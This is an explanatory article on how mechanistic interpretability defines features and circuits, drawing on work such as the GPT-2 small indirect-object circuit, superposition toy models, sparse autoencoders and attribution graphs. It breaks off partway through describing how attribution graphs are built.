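# Definitions of circuits and features in mechanistic interpretability, and whether findings from small models hold in large transformers

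## What are features and circuits meant to explain, and in which models are they studied?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but not the computation it ends up performing. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down what the weights do together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes recovering that computation as reverse engineering in three steps. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

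A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as a word being a person's name, or the internal structure that represents it. A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a particular computation. Researchers use both words in several senses. Most current work is on transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but some of the field's best-known theory comes from much simpler networks.

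### Inside a transformer

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary", as an English speaker would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) filled 15 similar sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". It remains a common test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

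GPT-2 small first splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word, and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each. It then computes further vectors from these. An activation vector is any such list of intermediate values, at one place in the network, for one token of one input. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, but the activations change. For example, replacing "Mary" with "Alice" changes the activations at that token and at later ones.

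At each token position the looked-up vector starts a running total, the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. If h is the stream before a layer, then, leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added, so a researcher can measure how much each addition raised the logit for "Mary" relative to the one for "John". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel because the stream itself does no processing.

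Attention heads move information between positions. The stream at the final "to" initially contains nothing about Mary, so some head has to bring her name there. A head assigns weights to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, applies a linear function to it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves.

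GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues traced the last step of the Mary prompt to a few heads in the late layers, which they called name mover heads. At the final position, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through each head's value and output matrices and converted the result to token scores. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

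A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a list of values that is typically four times as long, then applies a nonlinear function to each value, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix brings the list back to the width of the stream. The block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the nonlinear function and the b terms are constants.

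Each value in the middle list is a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses that word only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, as σ does by acting on each value separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense, because rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read from it or write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate there to mean anything.

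The number of parts in a network depends on the size of the unit chosen, usually called granularity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counted 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

### Removing activations and swapping them

A head's attention pattern shows where it takes information from, but not whether the answer depends on that head. To test this, researchers can use ablation, which means removing a part's contribution and running the model again. The crudest version sets the part's output to zero, which gave noisy results when Wang and colleagues tried it. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the part's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name was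 the right answer. This average preserves the information that a head is passing on a name but removes which name it is.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the one the same part produced on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, and on the Mary prompt it could go like this:

1. Take the original sentence as the clean prompt. Make a corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John".
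2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved version.
4. Measure how far the score of "Mary" falls relative to "John", then repeat for every other head.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising, and it tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results for the same head. If a later part of the model needs the right signal from both heads A and B, noising either head breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If the signal from either head is enough, noising one has no effect, while denoising one restores the answer.

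This kind of redundancy occurs in practice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. An experimenter who only removes parts one at a time will therefore underestimate how much the original heads contribute.

The corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. In the example above, both prompts have names in the same three places, so a head that only signals "this token is a name" produces much the same output in both runs, and patching it changes little. Replacing all the names with new ones would help researchers identify more of the components involved, but they would learn less about what each one tracks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed, in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that the choice of metric and corruption method can change a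 researcher's interpretation.

### Polysemantic neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties instead of standing for one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal.

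A neuron can also come to represent several features without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their example is a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines a different next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the correct token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features.

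How polysemantic a neuron looks also depends on which of its activations one inspects. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and found that the strongest activations of individual neurons were about as coherent as those of units from a learned dictionary. When they sampled from the neurons' whole range of activation, coherence dropped noticeably.

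The learned dictionaries in such comparisons are mostly of two types. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few directions, one for each nonzero value. The training loss adds the squared error of the rebuilt vector to a penalty that pushes most values to zero. Each learned unit is called a latent. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers prefer this word to "feature" because "feature" already refers to several ideas, and a latent may not match anything the studied network uses.

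Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, and the error can considerably worsen a model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put an SAE with 16 million latents inside GPT-4, so that the model ran on reconstructed activations, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

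A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it approximates a computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation vector. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters to trace circuits through MLP blocks. This is awkward with SAEs because a typical SAE latent combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. More recent transcoders are wide, with 163,840 latents each in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). A cross-layer variant also predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLP blocks.

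### Four kinds of model

Findings about features and circuits rest on experiments with quite different networks.

| Kind of model | Example | Attention? | Predicts text? | True features known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy autoencoder on synthetic data | 20 inputs squeezed through 5 dimensions | No | No | Yes, by construction |
| Small transformer on a narrow or synthetic task | Modular addition | Yes | No | The task is known exactly, the learned method is not |
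| Small pretrained language model | GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large language model | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The best-known results on superposition come from the toy autoencoders in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input x is a list of n synthetic numbers, each counted as one feature. Each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). A later experiment in the same paper trains the network to output absolute values instead. Neither experiment involves text, tokens, positions or attention. The setup is useful because the experimenter knows the features beforehand and can see directly how W stores them. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers still use the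 setup, for example in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026).

Small transformers trained on a narrow task are a step closer to language models. One such task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed third number, as a clock does with hours. A small transformer learned to do this with a Fourier transform. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers understood this method only in retrospect. The task has few enough inputs that researchers can check an explanation against all of them, which is impossible for English.

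Some well-known models fall between the second and third rows of the table. The transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* have at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and the one in *Towards Monosemanticity* has a single layer, but all of these models predict ordinary text.

GPT-2 small has all the standard parts and was trained on web text, but is small enough to test its 144 heads one at a time. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of them roles in the Mary task, but left the MLP blocks largely unexamined. Exact patching needs a separate run for every part, which takes a lot of compute in larger models. Li and Subramani instead used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each part, for all parts at once. "Large" models here range from open models with a few billion parameters to GPT-4 and its successors.

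The claim that a finding transfers from small models to large ones can therefore refer to several separate steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. Going from a toy autoencoder to any transformer adds attention and a residual stream, and it also changes the training objective. The toy networks minimise squared error, while language models minimise the logarithmic loss used in the one-neuron example. Bricken and colleagues argue that this loss favours polysemantic neurons in cases where squared error does not necessarily do so. Going from a narrow task to general text means that the same heads and neurons must serve many tasks. Going from GPT-2 small to a large model increases the number of parts, and researchers usually also switch from studying single heads to studying learned latents, so a different result may reflect the method rather than the model.

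Whether "circuit" refers to the same kind of object in different papers is a separate question from what a result in one kind of model shows about another. The question of meaning has to come first, because nobody can check whether a circuit recurs in a larger model without deciding what would count as the same circuit.

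## What counts as a feature?

Many circuits have features as their nodes, so the meaning of "circuit" depends partly on the meaning of "feature". The word began as a label for things researchers kept finding, such as neurons in vision models that respond to curves, or a direction in word vectors that separates masculine words from feminine ones. Elhage and colleagues found it difficult to turn this usage into a definition and offered three candidates.

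### Three working definitions

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too inclusive. If "cat" and "car" are features of an image, then so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features rather than features. The definition also doesn't explain why the same properties, such as curves, appear in many networks.

A narrower definition counts a property as a feature only if people can understand it. This fits the familiar examples, but it excludes anything a network has discovered that people haven't. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If it relied on a chemical structure that chemists had never described, that structure ought to count as a feature even though nobody would recognise it.

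The last definition that "Toy Models of Superposition" considers is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because vision models above a certain size reliably have them. For properties that share a polysemantic neuron in today's models, the hope is that a larger model would give each its own neuron. Presumably no network would devote a neuron to "cat plus car", so the definition excludes such mixtures. It also doesn't require anyone to understand a property for it to count as a feature.

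Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this large-network definition in mind, but they were not strongly attached to it and thought it unwise to settle on any definition too early. They admitted that it is slightly circular. It also works like a limit in calculus, because the network size at which a property gets its own neuron can vary by property. If features differ in importance, any particular feature should eventually get a neuron as networks grow, yet at every size a large share of features may still lack one. The definition is therefore useful for curve detectors, which researchers have already found in many models. Much more often, researchers have seen a property only in polysemantic neurons, and the definition then refers to a network that nobody has trained.

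### Features as directions

Much research leaves open which properties count and asks how a network stores them. The usual answer is that each feature has a direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if the activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each had a direction. Only the step from the feature values to the activation vector has to be linear. Working out whether a review is sarcastic may take much nonlinear computation, but the network can store the result as one number along one direction.

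A representation can fail this test. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, the values x = 0.37 and y = 0.5 give t = 0.35. The first decimal place holds a rounded version of x and the rest holds y, so neither has a direction of its own. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this often, because most of a network's computation is linear and a later layer would have to unpack the numbers before using them.

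Whether a representation is linear also depends on which features one looks for. In a comment on the web edition of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes a transformer that others had trained to predict moves in the game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes, which look for a single direction per property, could not. The model evidently used this information, because changing the activations to encode a different board made it output legal moves for that board. This looked like good evidence against linear representation.

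Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, suggested that the model might be using other features. Nanda then found that linear probes can classify each piece as the current player's or the opponent's. The model predicts moves for both sides, so a black piece is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, and no fixed direction can represent "black". Olah made the prediction before anyone had evidence for it, so Nanda counts the result as a real test that the linear hypothesis passed. The episode also suggests that the hypothesis is hard to refute, since a failed probe can always mean that the researcher chose the wrong features. The Othello case is persuasive because Nanda could edit the model's representation of the board along the new directions, and the model then predicted legal moves for the edited board.

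Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions best represent every concept, from a weak version, in which they best represent only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version. Linear probes work for many concepts and models, and adding a direction to the activations can change behaviour in the intended way. Because of several counterexamples, they treat linear representation as an approximation that holds in some settings.

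### Features with more than one dimension

Some counterexamples are features that need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the inputs. A list with one entry is the familiar case, while a feature with two entries occupies a plane. They keep the part of the linear hypothesis that treats the activation vector as a sum of contributions from separate features, and reject only the claim that every feature lies along a line.

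Any two one-dimensional features would make a two-dimensional one if a researcher listed their values together, so the definition needs a condition that excludes such pairs. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own axis, are an example of parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

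Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. One score is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fall inside a narrow band across the plane, which is high when the feature is often inactive in some direction. They grouped about 25,000 SAE latents from one layer of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, scored them and examined their shapes. In three clusters the points formed circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. All three clusters ranked in the top 28 on a combination of the two scores.

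Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, also has circles for days and months. To find out whether it uses them, Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". It answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. Positions between the days are also meaningful, with "very early on Monday" lying towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

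This is good evidence that some features have more than one dimension, but not that many do. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 clusters from Mistral and found no other clearly irreducible feature that they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering misses them.

The circles are also a problem for another common usage, which counts each SAE latent as a feature. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on synthetic points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with two latents used both for every point. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at a time. These directions changed with the random seed. The circle was the same in every case, so under this usage the features would depend partly on the SAE's size and random seed.

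### The structure and the property it represents

The three working definitions are about properties of the input, while a direction or a latent is inside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers have long separated the two, calling the internal structure that represents a property the vehicle and the property itself the content.

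*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features in the internal sense: individual neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements of an SAE, and the components of a circuit. Today the term most often refers to dictionary elements. All four are parts of a model that researchers can intervene on, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. For their own argument, they count any subspace of a representation as a feature and require separate evidence that the feature means anything.

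Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, assumes that real underlying factors generated the data, such as an object's position and the lighting in a photograph. Its researchers ask which assumptions would allow a method to recover these factors, usually up to their order and scale. A proposed list of features can then be right or wrong, depending on whether it matches the factors. Most interpretability research doesn't assume that such factors exist, so a set of directions that reconstructs activations well may be one of many that do.

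Confusing the structure with the property leads to mistakes because the two need not match one to one. A polysemantic neuron is one structure that responds to several properties, and one property may also be represented by several structures. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other layers and components. "We found the refusal feature" could mean that the model represents refusal, or that this direction is where it does so, and evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. When a large model uses a direction to represent a property that a small model represents with a neuron, whether the feature has recurred depends on whether "feature" means the property or the structure.

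Barez and colleagues offer an operational definition that combines the two senses. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure can be a direction, a plane or a curved surface. They are less clear about what counts as a concept. In one passage they say it need not have a natural human description, but in another they require it to be human-interpretable.

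The definition requires both prediction and causal relevance. Prediction alone is not enough because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that predict whether a model will refuse. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations would not change whether the model refuses. The definition also requires prediction because a large enough change to the activations along almost any direction can disturb a model's output, whatever that direction normally tracks.

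Evidence can support the predictive half of this definition without settling the causal half. GPT-2 small represents the days of the week on a circle, and position on the circle predicts the day. But the model answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so the task that showed a causal role in Mistral cannot be used to test for one in GPT-2 small. The circle may still play a causal role in other tasks. Until someone tests that, GPT-2 small has a day-of-the-week feature if prediction is enough, but it is unknown whether it has one under the operational definition.

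### How many features is "day of the week"?

| What counts as a feature | Number for "day of the week" |
|---|---|
| Any function of the input | At least 128, because there are 2⁷ ways to sort seven days into "yes" and "no" |
| A property people understand | One for the day, or seven for the separate days, or more with groups such as the weekend |
| A property with its own neuron in a large enough network | Unknown |
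| A direction | Seven if each day has one, or two if the axes of the plane are the features |
| An SAE latent | Depends on the SAE: two or ten for the synthetic circle |
| An irreducible multidimensional feature | One |
| A structure that is predictive and causally relevant | At least one in Mistral 7B, undecided in GPT-2 small |

Engels and colleagues found that the clusters usually have a further axis for overall intensity, so their shape is closer to a cone than to a circle. Counting that axis would raise the number of directions from two to three.

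The choice matters because superposition means having more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give an exact test using a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. The representation is in superposition if WᵀW, the table of dot products between all pairs of directions, has no inverse, which happens whenever there are more directions than dimensions they span.

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle and each day is a feature with a direction of length one. Seven directions then share two dimensions, so the test finds superposition, even if the network has thousands of unused dimensions. The dot product between neighbouring days is cos(360°/7), or about 0.62, so when Monday is active, it produces a signal of 0.62 along Tuesday's direction. A false signal that one active feature produces along another's direction is called interference. If the whole circle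 is instead one two-dimensional feature, there is no superposition, and the overlap correctly reflects that Monday and Tuesday are neighbours.

The seven directions don't fit the usual picture of superposition well either, in which features have almost orthogonal directions and so interfere only slightly. Days three apart on the circle have a dot product of about −0.90, where orthogonal directions would have 0 and opposite directions −1.

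The same ambiguity can change whether a whole network counts as having more features than dimensions. Mistral's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions. A network of that width could store 1,000 unrelated cycles of seven values, each in its own plane at right angles to the rest, using 2,000 dimensions in total. Counting every value as a feature gives 7,000 features, counting cycles gives 1,000, and counting axes gives 2,000. Only the first count exceeds the number of dimensions, although the activations are identical in all three cases. For multidimensional features, the useful comparison is therefore between the network's width and the total number of dimensions the features need, not the number of features.

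Other definitions make it too easy to conclude that a network has more features than dimensions. If any function of the input can be a feature, every network does, because two dimensions that hold "cat" and "car" also hold every weighted mixture of the two. Counting SAE latents as features has a similar effect, because researchers choose how many latents to include. Engels and colleagues gave each of their Mistral SAEs 65,536 latents, sixteen times the width of the activations, and only about 1,000 of them ended up unused.

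The large-network definition makes the claim more specific because it implies that a network in superposition simulates, with some noise, a larger network that has one neuron for each feature. However, nobody can inspect that larger network to count the features.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct number of features. They note that the number and granularity of an SAE's latents depend on the experimenter's choices. This variation, which researchers often treat as a defect, is one only if the network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, the claim that a network has more features than dimensions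 is incomplete unless it specifies which features it counts.

Some decompositions are still better than others. Engels and colleagues compared two ways of locating the weekday circle in layer 8 of Mistral. One fitted a plane to the activations from the day prompts, and the other used the plane from the SAE cluster. Interventions at layer 8 worked slightly better with the fitted plane. When they used the same planes to intervene at layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect, while the SAE plane worked about as well as it had at layer 8. Experiments like this can show that one plane describes the model better than another, but they are less useful for choosing between one circular feature and seven separate day features, because both descriptions refer to the same plane. The positions for early and late Monday favour the circle, though someone who prefers seven features could describe late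 Monday as a blend of Monday and Tuesday.

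## What counts as a circuit?

Most definitions treat a circuit as a graph whose nodes are parts of a network's computation and whose edges are the effects of one part on another. The definitions differ on which parts can be nodes, how to measure an effect, and how many inputs a single graph should cover. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) observed that studies of mechanisms often don't define their basic units explicitly, and Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls the term "circuit" "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined". The Mary prompt is a good test case because researchers have used both attention heads and much smaller pieces of the weights to describe how GPT-2 small completes it.

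### Features joined by weights

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed a definition in 2020 in which a circuit's nodes are features, or meaningful directions in a model's activations, and weights connect them. Nanda similarly defines a circuit as the part of a model's weights and nonlinear functions that computes later features from earlier ones. Such a circuit can end partway through the network. For example, some vision models have a separate neuron for curves of each orientation, and the circuit that detects curves of a given orientation ends at the corresponding neuron. A circuit that runs from the input to the output, as in the Mary task, is an end-to-end circuit.

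A circuit whose edges are weights describes the network in general, because the weights are the same for every input. Between neighbouring layers, an edge is a single weight. For units further apart, researchers multiply the matrices between them to get a virtual weight. In the simplest case, one unit adds a vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and a later unit takes the dot product of the stream with a second vector. If the two vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0), the virtual weight is their dot product, 2, so an activation of 0.5 in the earlier unit adds 1 to the later unit's input.

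A large virtual weight may have no effect in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ranked the connections of a latent that makes an 18-layer language model more likely to output the names of games. Many of the connections with the largest virtual weights had no clear relation to games. When millions of latents share one residual stream, some pairs have a large virtual weight but are never active together, so the connection has no effect. Many more of the top connections made sense when the ranking also accounted for how strongly the two latents are active together. However, this promoted some pairs with tiny virtual weights, so the new ranking depended heavily on the text data as well as on the weights.

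A circuit of this kind can therefore be wrong because a node doesn't represent the property it is labeled with, or because an edge connects features that never occur together. Features at different tokens add another difficulty. In the Mary prompt, one feature might be "this name has appeared before", at the second "John", and another might be "the next word is Mary", at the final "to". Information moves from one token to the other only through attention, and attention patterns change with the prompt, so no fixed weight connects the two features.

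### Subgraphs of heads and MLP blocks

Wang and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph M, whose nodes are terms in the model's calculation, such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit C is a subgraph of M responsible for some behaviour. Because of the residual stream, each component has an edge to every component in later layers. Finding a circuit means deciding which of these edges to keep.

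To compare the circuit C with the full model, Wang and colleagues ablate every node outside C and call the resulting output C(x). If C(x) does much worse on the task than the full model, the circuit is missing something. They take their averages from sentences with three different names because every Mary sentence repeats a name. An average over Mary sentences would still carry the signal that a name repeats, so a head that only sends this signal would look unnecessary.

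They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on a head. Path patching replaces the head's output only where a chosen later part receives it without going through another head, which separates direct effects from indirect ones. The search began as follows:

1. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". (The number before the point is the layer, counting from zero, and the number after it is the head.) These are the name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the preference, so these heads normally work against the right answer.
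2. Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so the next thing to explain was why they attend to "Mary". Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, and four heads stood out. They called these S-inhibition heads, because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence, "John".
3. They then looked for the heads that influence the S-inhibition heads, and continued back to the early layers.

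The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Token where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this token |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and send a similar signal by this other route |
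| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from both |
| Name mover heads | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Final "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Together these heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

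The 26 heads cannot do the task without the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running in their main experiments. In earlier trials, they found that the model could still do the task when they removed any one block after the first, but not when they removed all of them. The circuit therefore shows which heads the task needs when the MLP blocks are working.

A circuit also describes only one task, and the same heads may do other things elsewhere, so a head's label in one circuit is a poor guide to its role in another. Induction heads, for example, are best known for continuing repeated text. If a passage contains A followed by B, and A appears again, they help the model predict B. In the Mary circuit, their output instead helps signal that "John" is a repeat.

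### Can one view be rewritten as the other?

By 2022, researchers used two views of circuits, one based on features and the other on subgraphs. Nanda compared them in a comment on Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a post about a method for testing explanations of networks. In the feature view, a feature can be any direction and need not correspond to a head or a neuron. In the subgraph view, researchers select components and don't have to show that any of them represents a feature. A whole head's output can also vary in many directions (64 in GPT-2 small), so it is unclear which feature the head would represent.

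A Redwood researcher replied that the contrast was slightly misleading, because researchers are free to rewrite the model's graph as long as the result is equivalent. An MLP block can be one node, or it can be two:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

Suppose f(x) is the part of the block's output that lies along a feature direction. If the output is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the first node is (3, 0) and the second is the remainder, (0, 4). A circuit can then include the first node and leave out the second. Nanda asked whether the subgraph view could cover features as directions, and the researcher said it could.

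The reply shows that one notation can express both views, but it doesn't help choose between circuits, because the equation holds for any function f, including useless ones. The further claim that the remainder doesn't matter for the behaviour still needs evidence.

Causal scrubbing also requires more than a subgraph. A hypothesis consists of a graph that gives the same results as the model on the dataset, a simpler graph that describes the computation, and a mapping from the nodes of the simpler graph to those of the model. The test replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a duplicate token head signals only where the repeated name is, its output from another sentence with the repeat in the same place should work just as well. If performance falls, the model was using something that the hypothesis leaves out.

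Other methods require less. ACDC, an automated search that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only a dataset and a measure of performance. It goes through the edges of the model's graph and discards those it can remove with little effect, leaving a subgraph without labels. In the comments on the Redwood Research post, one of ACDC's authors described it as a way to develop a hypothesis, and causal scrubbing mostly as a way to test one. "Circuit" can therefore refer either to a set of components with a stated role for each, as in the Mary circuit, or to the subgraph that remains after an automated search.

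### Latents as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used latents as the nodes of a subgraph. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream. This allowed them to write each activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of a latent, each f is how active that latent is, b is a constant and ε is the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct. The equation is exact because ε contains all the error, which was 1 to 15% of the variance. It has the same form as the Redwood researcher's rewriting of the MLP block, except that its first part comes from a trained dictionary.

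Marks and colleagues kept the nodes and edges whose estimated causal effect, averaged over the dataset, exceeded a threshold. In one example, the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is how much the metric changes when researchers replace its value on the first prompt with its value on the second. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients instead of patching every latent. If the metric rises by 0.2 for each unit of a latent's activation, and the activation is 3 higher on the second prompt, the estimated effect is 0.6. To make the estimates more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values.

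A sparse feature circuit therefore describes a task, like the circuit of 26 heads, and similar ablation tests can show that it is incomplete. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is biased in favour of the latents because some of the 100 nodes are error terms, and each error term is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

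Small circuits are easier to read but may explain little. One circuit with 86 nodes covered sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the boundary of the clause, and others promote particular verb forms. The pathway is plausible and its nodes affect the output, but with everything else ablated they recover only about a fifth of the behaviour (a faithfulness score of 0.21, where the full model scores 1).

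### Attribution graphs for a single prompt

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, also use latents as nodes, though they call them features. Their graphs describe one prompt at a time and refer to a substitute for the original model. They build one in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder and use it in place of all the MLP blocks. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, this replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about half of the test prompts.
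2. For the prompt they want to explain, they add back the transcoder's errors. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation terms at the values they had in the original model. The result, a local replacement model, gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
3. They draw a graph with nodes for the active latents, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activation of the earlier node times the weight that connects it to the later one. Since attention is frozen, a latent's total input is simply the sum of its incoming edges.
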